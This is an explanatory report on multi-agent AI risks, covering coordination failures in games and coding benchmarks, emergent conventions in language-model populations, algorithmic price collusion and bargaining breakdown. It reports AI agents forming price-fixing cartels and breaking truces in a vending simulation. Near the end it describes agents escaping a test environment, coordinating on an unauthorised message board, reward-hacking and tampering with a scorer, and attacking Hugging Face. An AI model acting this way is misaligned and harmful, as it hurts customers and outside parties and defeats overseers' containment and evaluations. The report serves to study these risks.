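| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was playable, which encouraged agents to rely on what the hints literally revealed. All four methods look equally good when an agent plays only with itself, so the usual test would not have shown the difference.

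Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club. They averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. With Other-Play, 45% of games ended early because the pair had made too many mistakes, compared with 85% with self-play. The trial was small and preliminary, but both agents played the same decks, and Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20.

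Other-Play needs someone to specify the symmetries, and it removes only the conventions that depend on them. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play the fifth card", a convention that stays the same however the colours are shuffled. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play agents also tend to use a hint about a card's number as a signal to play it.

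Later work exposed an agent to many conventions during training. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in Overcooked. In one kitchen layout, people scored higher with the agent trained this way than with an expert human partner, though the statistical evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.045). Researchers have therefore considerably reduced the problem of self-play's arbitrary conventions, at least in games.

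### Agents that can talk

Unlike the Hanabi agents, language models can explain their plans in ordinary words. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating and reasoning about others, whereas greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse.

Early teams of language models nevertheless failed in mundane ways. Mert Cemri of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues studied more than 150 failed attempts at programming and mathematics problems by teams built on GPT-4o. According to *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, they sorted the failures into three categories with 14 subtypes:

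- *Poor specification* includes agents that lose track of their role or of the conversation so far.
- *Inter-agent misalignment* includes withholding information and failing to ask for clarification. "Misalignment" here means that the agents are out of step with each other.
- *Poor verification* includes stopping without checking that the team has achieved its goal.

Better instructions raised one system's accuracy on mathematics problems from 84.3% to 89%, and reorganising the agents' roles raised it to 88.8%. The gains on programming were smaller, with the largest from 89.6% to 91.5%. Faults that clearer instructions and an extra check can reduce look like ordinary engineering faults, and a single agent can also forget instructions or stop too early.

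*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly what is lost when two agents divide a job. Each of its 652 tasks involves adding two features to the same software. The features are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. In one condition, a single agent adds both. In the other, two agents add one feature each, seeing only that feature's description and working on separate copies of the code. They can message each other at any time, and they succeed if the combined program passes the tests for both features.

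Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent working alone. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Talking to each other did not significantly improve the agents' success, although they spent up to 20% of their steps on it. It did reduce clashing edits. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of pairs had clashing edits, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that did not work together. In one case, they never discussed which values their code should use.

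Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's work would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and the remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a question unanswered. Khatua and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that part of the problem comes from training models to distrust claims they cannot check. That distrust is sensible with a user who may be trying to mislead the model, but a partner working on a separate copy of the code can offer only claims that the agent cannot check.

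### Missing information or poor coordination?

The single agent in CooperBench had two advantages, since it didn't need a partner and could read both descriptions. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tried to separate the effects of these advantages. In their tasks, two developers each give a request to their own agent without knowing about the other. For instance, one wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and the other wants an option to sort it in reverse. One program can do both, so neither developer has to give anything up, but each agent may rewrite the same line in a way that is incompatible with the other's change.

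The table gives the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 tasks. In "colliding" tasks, the requests call for incompatible changes to the same code unless someone reconciles them. In "connecting" tasks, the two pieces of code have to work together, so details such as the format of the data passed between them must match.

| Arrangement | Colliding tasks | Connecting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
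| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| The same, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

Most of the loss disappears when each agent knows what the other has to do. The agents in the row above could have learned this by asking, so the problem is largely that they don't use the communication channel well. But the last row may overstate how much good communication would help, because an agent that has both requests can try to carry out both.

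Agents sometimes failed even after agreeing on a correct design, because each left the merging to the other or because one changed the style of its quotation marks. When agents worked in turn, giving them a history of earlier edits raised the share of handovers in which they overwrote their predecessor's work from 15% to 30%. They apparently took edits made for someone else's request to be failed attempts to fulfil their own.

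Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks in which the two requests affect each other, so these rates don't estimate how often agents will clash in ordinary projects.

### Alignment, capability or engineering?

Little of this is an alignment failure in Christiano's sense, since the agents were generally trying to do what their developers asked. Nor is it mainly a lack of individual skill. Code that did not meet the requirements caused 92% of the single agent's failures. When agents worked at the same time on colliding tasks, in 58% of the failures each agent's code passed its own tests but no way of combining the two worked.

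Another experiment improved the agents' individual work by letting them check their code against the tests. The single agent's success rate on colliding tasks rose from 62% to 98%, but the two agents, each with the tests for its own request, reached only 38%. Perfecting each agent separately would therefore leave most of the problem in place. The pair lacks a capability that nobody can measure by testing an agent alone.

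The failure is also partly an engineering problem with a familiar solution. Letting the agents take turns recovered most of the loss at about the same cost. Taking turns becomes impractical in a large organisation, where each of a hundred agents might have to wait for 99 others. Sending every request to one central planner would create a similar bottleneck.

So far, better models have not removed the problem. In CooperBench, the leading models lost more from working in pairs than the weaker Qwen models, which rarely succeeded even alone. In the experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents that were unaware of each other did no better on colliding tasks than pairs of smaller open models, which averaged 19% success across all these tasks. Neither benchmark tests successive versions of one model, so the gap may be narrowing in ways these results can't show. Whether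 better communication skills will ease the problem, as Hammond and colleagues expect, is still an open question.

### Conventions in a population

Groups of agents can also coordinate successfully but settle on something that no one chose. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) used the *naming game*, a model of how shared words arise that goes back to work by Luc Steels in 1995. In each round, two of 24 copies of a language model were paired at random, and each named a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents could see their own last five rounds but were not told that they belonged to a population.

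With all four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter. Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, even with models that had shown no significant preference in their first choice. In a simpler version with only Q and M, populations of Llama 3 agents settled on M in all 40 runs.

Results from the related model Llama 3.1 suggest how this happens. Agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. After two failed rounds in which an agent had played M and then Q, it chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. By their third round, agents chose M about 56% of the time, and repeated interactions amplified this preference for M.

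The bias was therefore partly present in the individual agents, in how they responded to experience. A test of their first choice could not detect it. A developer could in principle find it by giving one agent many invented histories, but would first have to know which histories matter.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models might only be reproducing material about such games from their training data. When the researchers described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. The researchers also argued that the simulation's own code made agreement likely by having agents keep the last word that matched.

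Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this rule is a standard part of the naming game and does not explain how pairs that start with different words reach a common one. The models also treated the game as having a single partner, and sticking to the first successful word would have kept the population divided. Their best argument is that knowing the game gives no reason to prefer M to Q, so it does not explain the bias. The data leakage objection is more serious for research that treats the agents as models of human society than for research on AI systems, because deployed agents would follow the convention wherever it came from.

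An established convention meets the test for interaction failures more strictly than the car crash does. Once everyone else says M, an agent can only lose by saying Q, so a population could keep a bad convention even when every member responds perfectly to the others. However, the letters were harmless, and Flint Ashery and colleagues leave norms about subjects like gender and race to future work.

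Researchers tested whether a few agents could overturn a group's convention of using one letter by always using another. The share required varied widely with the model and the letter. In one Llama 3 population, 2% of the agents were enough, while one Llama 2 population changed only when 67% always used the other letter. Llama 3.1 agents that all began with Q switched to M even though none of them had been set to always use M.

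## How do AI systems come to collude, in markets and elsewhere?

A convention can suit every agent that follows it and still hurt people outside the group. If sellers' agents follow a convention of keeping prices high, customers pay more. This is *collusion*, cooperation that harms others. Sellers can collude without discussing prices, which economists call *tacit collusion*.

### Why a seller might not undercut

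Suppose two shops on the same street sell the same drinks. Every morning, each chooses a high price or a low one before seeing the other's choice. Their daily profits, in hundreds of dollars, are the same as the fishing companies' profits. Each shop earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns 0.

If the shops competed for only one day, both would charge the low price, for the same reason that both fishing companies fished hard. Customers would be worse off if both shops held back and charged the high price, whereas restraint by both fishing companies would have been good for the fish.

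Because the shops compete every day, each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose both charge the high price until one undercuts, and the low price forever after. Economists call this strategy a *grim trigger*. A shop that undercuts earns 5 that day but only 1 on every later day.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the shop cares about later profits. The *discount factor* δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit tomorrow. Let C be a seller's daily profit from colluding, D its profit on the day it undercuts, and N its profit when both compete. Colluding forever is worth C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth D today plus δN/(1 − δ) from then on. So the seller has no reason to undercut if

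C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

For the two shops, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, colluding is worth 30 and undercutting is worth 14, so the high price lasts. If δ is 0.3, colluding is worth about 4.3 and undercutting is worth about 5.4, so the high price does not last.

More sellers make collusion harder. If n sellers of identical goods share a monopoly's profit equally, one that slightly undercuts the rest can take nearly all of it for a day. If competition then reduces everyone's profit to zero, the condition for sustaining collusion becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The minimum δ is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten.

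Sellers are usually patient enough to keep prices high. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a seller that changes its price daily has a discount factor above 0.999. Getting started is harder, because charging the low price every day is also an equilibrium. Without talking, the sellers have to arrive at a high price, notice when someone cuts it and expect retaliation if they cut it themselves. In early laboratory experiments, pairs of human sellers often managed this, groups of three rarely did, and groups of four or more almost never did, though some later groups did better. This difficulty had long reassured competition authorities, but pricing software gave them less reason to be reassured.

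### Early warnings

Economists and competition lawyers worried about collusion between algorithms before AI safety researchers did. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, George Stigler, James Friedman and others developed the theory of how punishment sustains collusion. In 2008, the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that simple learning programs competing in a simulated market restricted their output, which raises prices.

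*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) lists several warnings from the following decade. The lawyers Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke explained in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 how pricing bots could form cartels. The OECD published a paper on algorithms and collusion in 2017, and the French and German competition authorities published a joint study in 2019. Regulators had already examined the concern when Dafoe and colleagues mentioned pricing software in 2020 as a possible harm from cooperative skill.

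### Two sellers that learned by trial and error

The early warnings left open whether independent programs would learn to collude. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) with two simulated sellers that set prices using *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning.

A Q-learning program keeps a table of numbers, each of which estimates the total future profit from charging a particular price in a particular situation. In this experiment, a situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices there were 225 situations, so each program's table had 3,375 entries.

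After each period, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α determines how fast new experience replaces old. For example, suppose α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. If the old estimate is 5, the program earns 0.3, and the best estimate in the new situation is 5.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04. At first the programs chose prices at random, but over time they experimented less and chose the price with the highest estimate more often. Nobody told them to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

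Calvano and colleagues measured the results with an index they call the *profit gain*:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% if the sellers earn what they would in a one-day equilibrium and 100% if they earn as much as a single owner of all the firms would. Across a wide range of learning settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the setting studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

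High profits alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs' behavior had stabilized, forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, and observed how the other responded.

The other program cut its own price in the next period. If both had been charging 1.78, it dropped its price to about 1.54 on average. The two then gradually raised their prices again, and in most cases the price war ended after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price first ended up worse off, typically losing 3–4% of its discounted profits. This punishment follows the same logic as the grim trigger but is more forgiving, as it has to be when programs sometimes cut prices only to experiment.

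Small forced price cuts provide further evidence of punishment. After such a cut, both programs lowered their prices even further before returning to the old level. Punishment would produce this pattern, while a system that was only drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first.

### Slow learners or bad learners?

One objection is that learning to collude this way takes too long to matter. Q-learning updates one entry at a time, and in a typical setting the programs needed about 850,000 periods for their strategies to stabilize. If each period lasted five minutes, that would take around eight years, during which the programs would often lose money on random prices.

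Calvano and colleagues replied that the programs started to raise their profits long before they finished learning, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. They also tested whether such training would carry over to a new opponent. When they paired programs that had trained against different opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the programs had learned was specific to their old opponent. The gain then rose almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training beforehand would therefore shorten the learning needed in the market but not eliminate it.

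Another objection is that the programs charged high prices by mistake. Waltman and Kaymak's results support this objection, because their programs restricted output even more when they could not remember past actions and so could not punish rivals. In 2015, three other researchers described a similar "collusion by mistake" in revenue management systems that ignored competitors.

The best reply comes from tests in which Calvano and colleagues made collusion impossible or irrational. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. In theory, collusion in their market is irrational when the discount factor, δ, is below about 0.4. The profit gain shrank as δ fell, to 16% at δ = 0.35, and about 12 points of that could come from the limited choice of prices alone. The gain rose slightly when δ fell even further, which the theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues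 attribute this to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

In about half the sessions, both programs had found their best response to each other, and on average a program could have gained only 0.2% by switching to its best response. This largely answers the objection that the programs are incompetent, at least once they have settled, but a clever rival might still be able to take advantage of them while they are learning. The collusion weakened considerably when another seller entered and left the market at random. The profit gain fell below 60%, and undercutting became profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

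### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

The stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred the dates from sudden pricing changes of the kind such software tends to produce. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread. A station might also have adopted the software because its local market was already changing, so they used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station, because a headquarters decision depends less on conditions at any one location.

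An earlier draft by Assad and colleagues (2021) reports that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it (Assad and colleagues, 2020). If the software were simply better at finding profitable prices, stations without competitors should have benefited too, as should a single adopter in a two-station market. Clark and Ershov conclude that the software may have softened competition.

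Nobody could force a real station to cut its price and watch the response, so the study cannot identify the mechanism as clearly as the simulation does. Software that had never learned a punishment strategy would also discourage undercutting if it quickly matched every price cut, and drivers would still pay more, because a station that cut its price would no longer win many customers.

### Language models as sellers

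The main practical objection to Q-learning doesn't apply to language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that a firm can use them without expensive training for its own market. The firm only has to describe the job in words.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put language-model agents in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. Two agents, each acting for one firm, set prices for 300 periods. Each saw both firms' recent prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. The agents could not talk to each other, and nobody told them that the competitor was a machine.

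The main experiment used GPT-4 with two sets of instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first also told the agent not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged bold experiments and mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually sells more of the product. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. Knowing that lower prices sell more doesn't explain the difference, because agents with the first instructions said yes every time Fish and colleagues asked them whether a lower price would sell more.

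In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first instructions. The agents charged 1.79 on average, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Their average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, a gain of about 43% on Calvano's index. That is much lower than the Q-learning programs' gain, and lower than GPT-4's with the same instructions, but the agents reached it in only 300 periods.

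To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues read the agents' notes. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. These effects are small, roughly 5% of a monopolist's markup, but they show that the written plans influenced the prices.

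The evidence that these agents punish price cuts is weaker than for Q-learning. With the first set of instructions, a competitor's price cut of 1 was associated with a cut of about 0.10 by the agent in the next period. With the second set, the agent's cut was only about 0.02. When an agent with the first set competed against one with the second, the agent with the second set charged less and earned more. Retaliation this mild may not make undercutting unprofitable.

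Another test fits poorly with the theory. Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, which should make collusion harder to sustain. Average prices hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689, and the agents expressed concern about price wars more often in their plans. The models may have been following familiar business advice against price wars rather than calculating whether a price cut would be profitable. Fish and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what in the training produces this caution. They add that future models might learn it from published antitrust cases and research like theirs.

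Language models can also collude in other ways. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) let models choose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the market between themselves. Fish and colleagues ran auctions in which two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. If they competed fully, each would bid about the full value and earn almost nothing. When their instructions stressed the benefits of low bids, the agents often bid well below the value, and each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value at the seller's expense.

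Researchers still dispute how robust these results are. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites one work about the fragility of collusion between AI agents and another arguing that the risk is serious enough to require certification before such agents make market decisions.

### Cartels in a simulated vending business

Fish and colleagues prevented their agents from communicating, but real business agents will often be able to send messages. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the startup Andon Labs, several AI agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a year. The agents can email each other, trade and send money. According to TechFeed, they know that their competitors are AI systems but not which models.

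Several models have formed open cartels. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised one that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and then congratulated itself. In a July 2026 test described by TechCrunch and quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and two competitors were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

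The theory of repeated pricing explains why such an agreement is fragile. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take most of the customers. If everyone really would sell out within days, the others had little future business in which to punish Sol. Talking helps sellers agree on a price, but they are still tempted to undercut it.

Claude Opus 5, which competed in the same test, was even less reliable as a partner. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi K3. At one point it flagged that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and a division of products.

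Newer models have not become steadily more or less collusive. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did. It also made less money, so a business owner who looked only at profit might prefer a more collusive model. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulated businesses, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and an unusually high proportion of them were about coordination.

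These results come from a small number of runs by one company, in a setting that encourages ruthlessness. *Andon Labs*, a page about the company's tests of Claude models, says that one model's instructions threatened agents with shutdown if they made too little profit. The results show that capable models will fix prices under pressure, but cannot show how often agents would do so in an ordinary business.

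### What the law covers

Competition law is much better suited to the vending cartels than to the silent agents, because it typically targets explicit agreements between competitors, such as emails proposing a minimum price. Calvano and colleagues explain that authorities have been lenient towards tacit collusion partly because they thought people could almost never achieve it, and partly because a remedy is hard to design. For a court, ordering a firm to ignore what its competitor charges is harder than ordering firms to stop talking about prices.

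Much of the recent legal action concerns an intermediate case, in which competitors use the same pricing service. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data, which it used to advise them all. The department proposed a settlement in November 2025. Also in 2025, California passed a law restricting shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data, and New York banned software that coordinates rents between landlords.

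When sellers use a shared service, investigators can find contracts and data transfers. Two sellers that independently buy a language model and ask it to maximise profit may leave no such evidence, and may not even know that their agents are colluding. In 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion. It answered no, although GPT-4 agents had done something very similar in the experiments.

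Prosecutors have begun to warn firms that pleading ignorance will not protect them. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Justice Department official Daniel Glad told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His statement concerns what companies should do to prevent violations, and it does not by itself make tacit collusion illegal.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of the market, which they could never do with a human manager. They could then force a price cut and check whether punishment follows. But banning suspicious instructions would not be enough to prevent collusion by language models, because the instructions that produced the highest prices looked innocent.

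### Does the seller's agent do anything wrong?

Tacit collusion meets the test for interaction failures. An agent that keeps its price high because a cut would start a costly price war is doing the best it can for its principal, the seller, given how the other agent will respond. This harms customers, who are third parties, and making each agent serve its own seller better would not protect them. In Calvano's simulations, programs that came closer to their best responses earned slightly more from collusion.

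Both fishing companies would welcome a way to solve their problem by enforcing restraint, but neither shop would want to end the collusion. Methods that help agents out of a prisoner's dilemma can therefore also make collusion easier. For example, repeated play with the same partner helped the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested to cooperate. If the players were shops, much of the gain from cooperating would come at their customers' expense.

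The result of the test is less clear for the vending cartels. An agent that emails competitors to fix prices serves an owner who wants to obey the law badly, since the emails could lead to prosecution. For that owner, the cartel is an ordinary alignment failure, and an agent that understood its instructions better would refuse to take part. The language models that charged high prices without any clear plan to punish undercutting are also a doubtful case, because some of them might have earned more by cutting their prices.

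### Agents that helped one another cheat

Agents can also collude against the company that runs them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how the agents had worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

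The OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately, but according to METR (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

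The board began with one agent that had concluded it could not solve its task legitimately. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted on it, and they soon found a general way to cheat on the test. They wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents most often wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others were looking for answers to particular tasks, or for login details and computing resources that the group could share. The agents rarely seemed to aim to deceive people. Their written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced them, but the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts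 to compare.

Much of this is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, as the robot vacuum cleaner did. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it assigned. If every agent had kept to those goals, none would have attacked Hugging Face. The incident is therefore an alignment failure under the test for interaction failures, and solving the single-agent problem would have prevented it.

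Reward hacking by separate agents explains the agents' motive better than it explains the scale of the incident. One agent found the initial opening to Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. An agent working alone might also have got in, but it could not have divided the research among hundreds of others or passed on its discoveries when its run ended. The incident therefore still counts as a multi-agent risk under the rule that Hammond and colleagues use.

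Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, which they called the "collective". This is the hardest behaviour to explain as individual reward hacking, because an agent interested only in its own score would have little reason to do it unless it thought it had already failed. Since most of the agents were copies of one model, they may have treated another copy's success as their own, or they may have carried over habits of teamwork from their training. The investigation does not establish which. A developer who tested one copy at a time could have discovered that it cheats, but not that it would give up its own chance of success to help other copies cheat.

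## Why would capable AI systems fail to reach a bargain?

In many disputes, the parties fail to reach an agreement that would help them all, and end up striking, suing or fighting. This is *bargaining breakdown*, the main form of conflict between agents whose goals differ.

Failing to reach a bargain is puzzling because fighting is wasteful. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states disputing a $100 prize. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning everything. Each state expects to gain 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

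More generally, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and fighting itself would inflict losses of c_A on A and c_B on B, measured as fractions of the prize. If neither state likes gambling and they can divide the prize freely, both prefer any peaceful split that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. This interval is the *bargaining range*. Its width is c_A + c_B, the total losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

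Fearon argues that a settlement could give each side the same expected gain as a war without the losses, so the common explanation that each side expected to gain more than it lost doesn't show why they fought instead of settling. He identifies three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to settle: hidden information, promises that nobody can enforce, and stakes that nobody can divide.

He leaves out leaders who are irrational, and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. The second kind serve their principals badly, which is a human version of an alignment failure. The remaining kinds of war could also occur between AI systems that serve their principals well.

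### A war between two faithful delegates

Suppose states A and B each leave their negotiations to an AI system that acts only in that state's interests. They are bargaining over a prize worth 100, and fighting would cost each side 20. B is either weak or strong, and only B's system has this information. A would win a war with probability 0.7 if B is weak and 0.3 if B is strong. A's system makes a single offer. If B's system rejects it, the states fight.

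| | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **B's expected result from war** | 30 − 20 = 10 | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| **A's expected result from war** | 70 − 20 = 50 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| **A's result if it offers 50** | 50 | 50 |
| **A's result if it offers 10** | 90 | 10 |

A weak B accepts 10, while a strong B accepts nothing below 50. Let q be the probability that B is weak, as A's system sees it. Offering 50 gives A 50 for certain. Offering 10 gives A

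90q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 80q

on average, which is more than 50 whenever q is above 0.5. If q is 0.6, offering 10 is worth 58. A's system therefore offers 10, and war follows whenever B is strong, which is 40% of the time. Each war destroys 40, so the average loss is 16.

Neither system has made a mistake. A's system took a gamble that favoured its state, and B's system, acting for a strong state, rejected an offer that was worse than fighting.

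B's system could announce that B is strong, but a weak B would make the same announcement, since it would get 50 instead of 10 if A believed the claim. Fearon shows that announcements that don't themselves affect either side's payoffs leave the risk of war unchanged in a model like this one. In July 1914, for example, Russian officials warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

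A state can show its strength more convincingly by doing something a weak state would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops, but such actions can themselves cause a war. A state can also weaken itself by revealing how strong it is. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not easily have corrected the Russians' mistake, because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

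*War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether any particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. Chance also plays a part in the example, because A's system makes the same offer every time and whether war follows depends on whether B happens to be strong.

### Can better rules prevent breakdown?

In this example, the two states would never fight if both were bound to an even split. A strong B would get the 50 it expects from war, and a weak B would get more than it expects. A would also get 50, compared with an average of 34 from fighting. But A would not choose this rule, because it expects 58 from making its own offer.

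For a large class of other bargains, no set of rules works. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller who owns an object and a buyer who might want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. Each value can lie anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap. One might want a trading procedure with four properties:

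- Each party does best by reporting its value honestly, if the other does too.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to put in money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure has all four. The seller gains by overstating the object's value, and the buyer by understating it. Making honesty worthwhile for both would take more money than the trade produces. The proof covers every form of haggling, because a mediator who knew both parties' strategies could ask for their true values and produce the same result.

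If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's. About 44% of worthwhile trades don't happen, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the potential gain is lost.

In one bargaining procedure that works well, both parties name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they miss a deal that would have produced a gain of 0.2.

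Smarter negotiators would not avoid this loss, because the theorem already assumes that both parties choose their strategies perfectly. To avoid it, they would have to change the situation, for instance by making values verifiable or by binding themselves to a procedure before learning what the object is worth to them. The theorem doesn't apply when only a few separate values are possible, so it doesn't cover the war between A and B.

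### Promises that nobody can enforce

States can also go to war when they know everything about each other. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory that yields 100 a year. A would have a 0.3 chance of winning a war for it this year, but new weapons will raise that chance to 0.7 from next year. A war costs each side 100, and the winner keeps the territory forever. Both states value income a year from now at 90% of its value today, so the territory's income from this year on is worth 1,000 today.

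If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = 600. If it waits, A can limit it to 20 a year from next year on, because B could then expect no more than that from fighting. Even if A gave B all of this year's income, B would get only 100 + 180 = 280, so B attacks.

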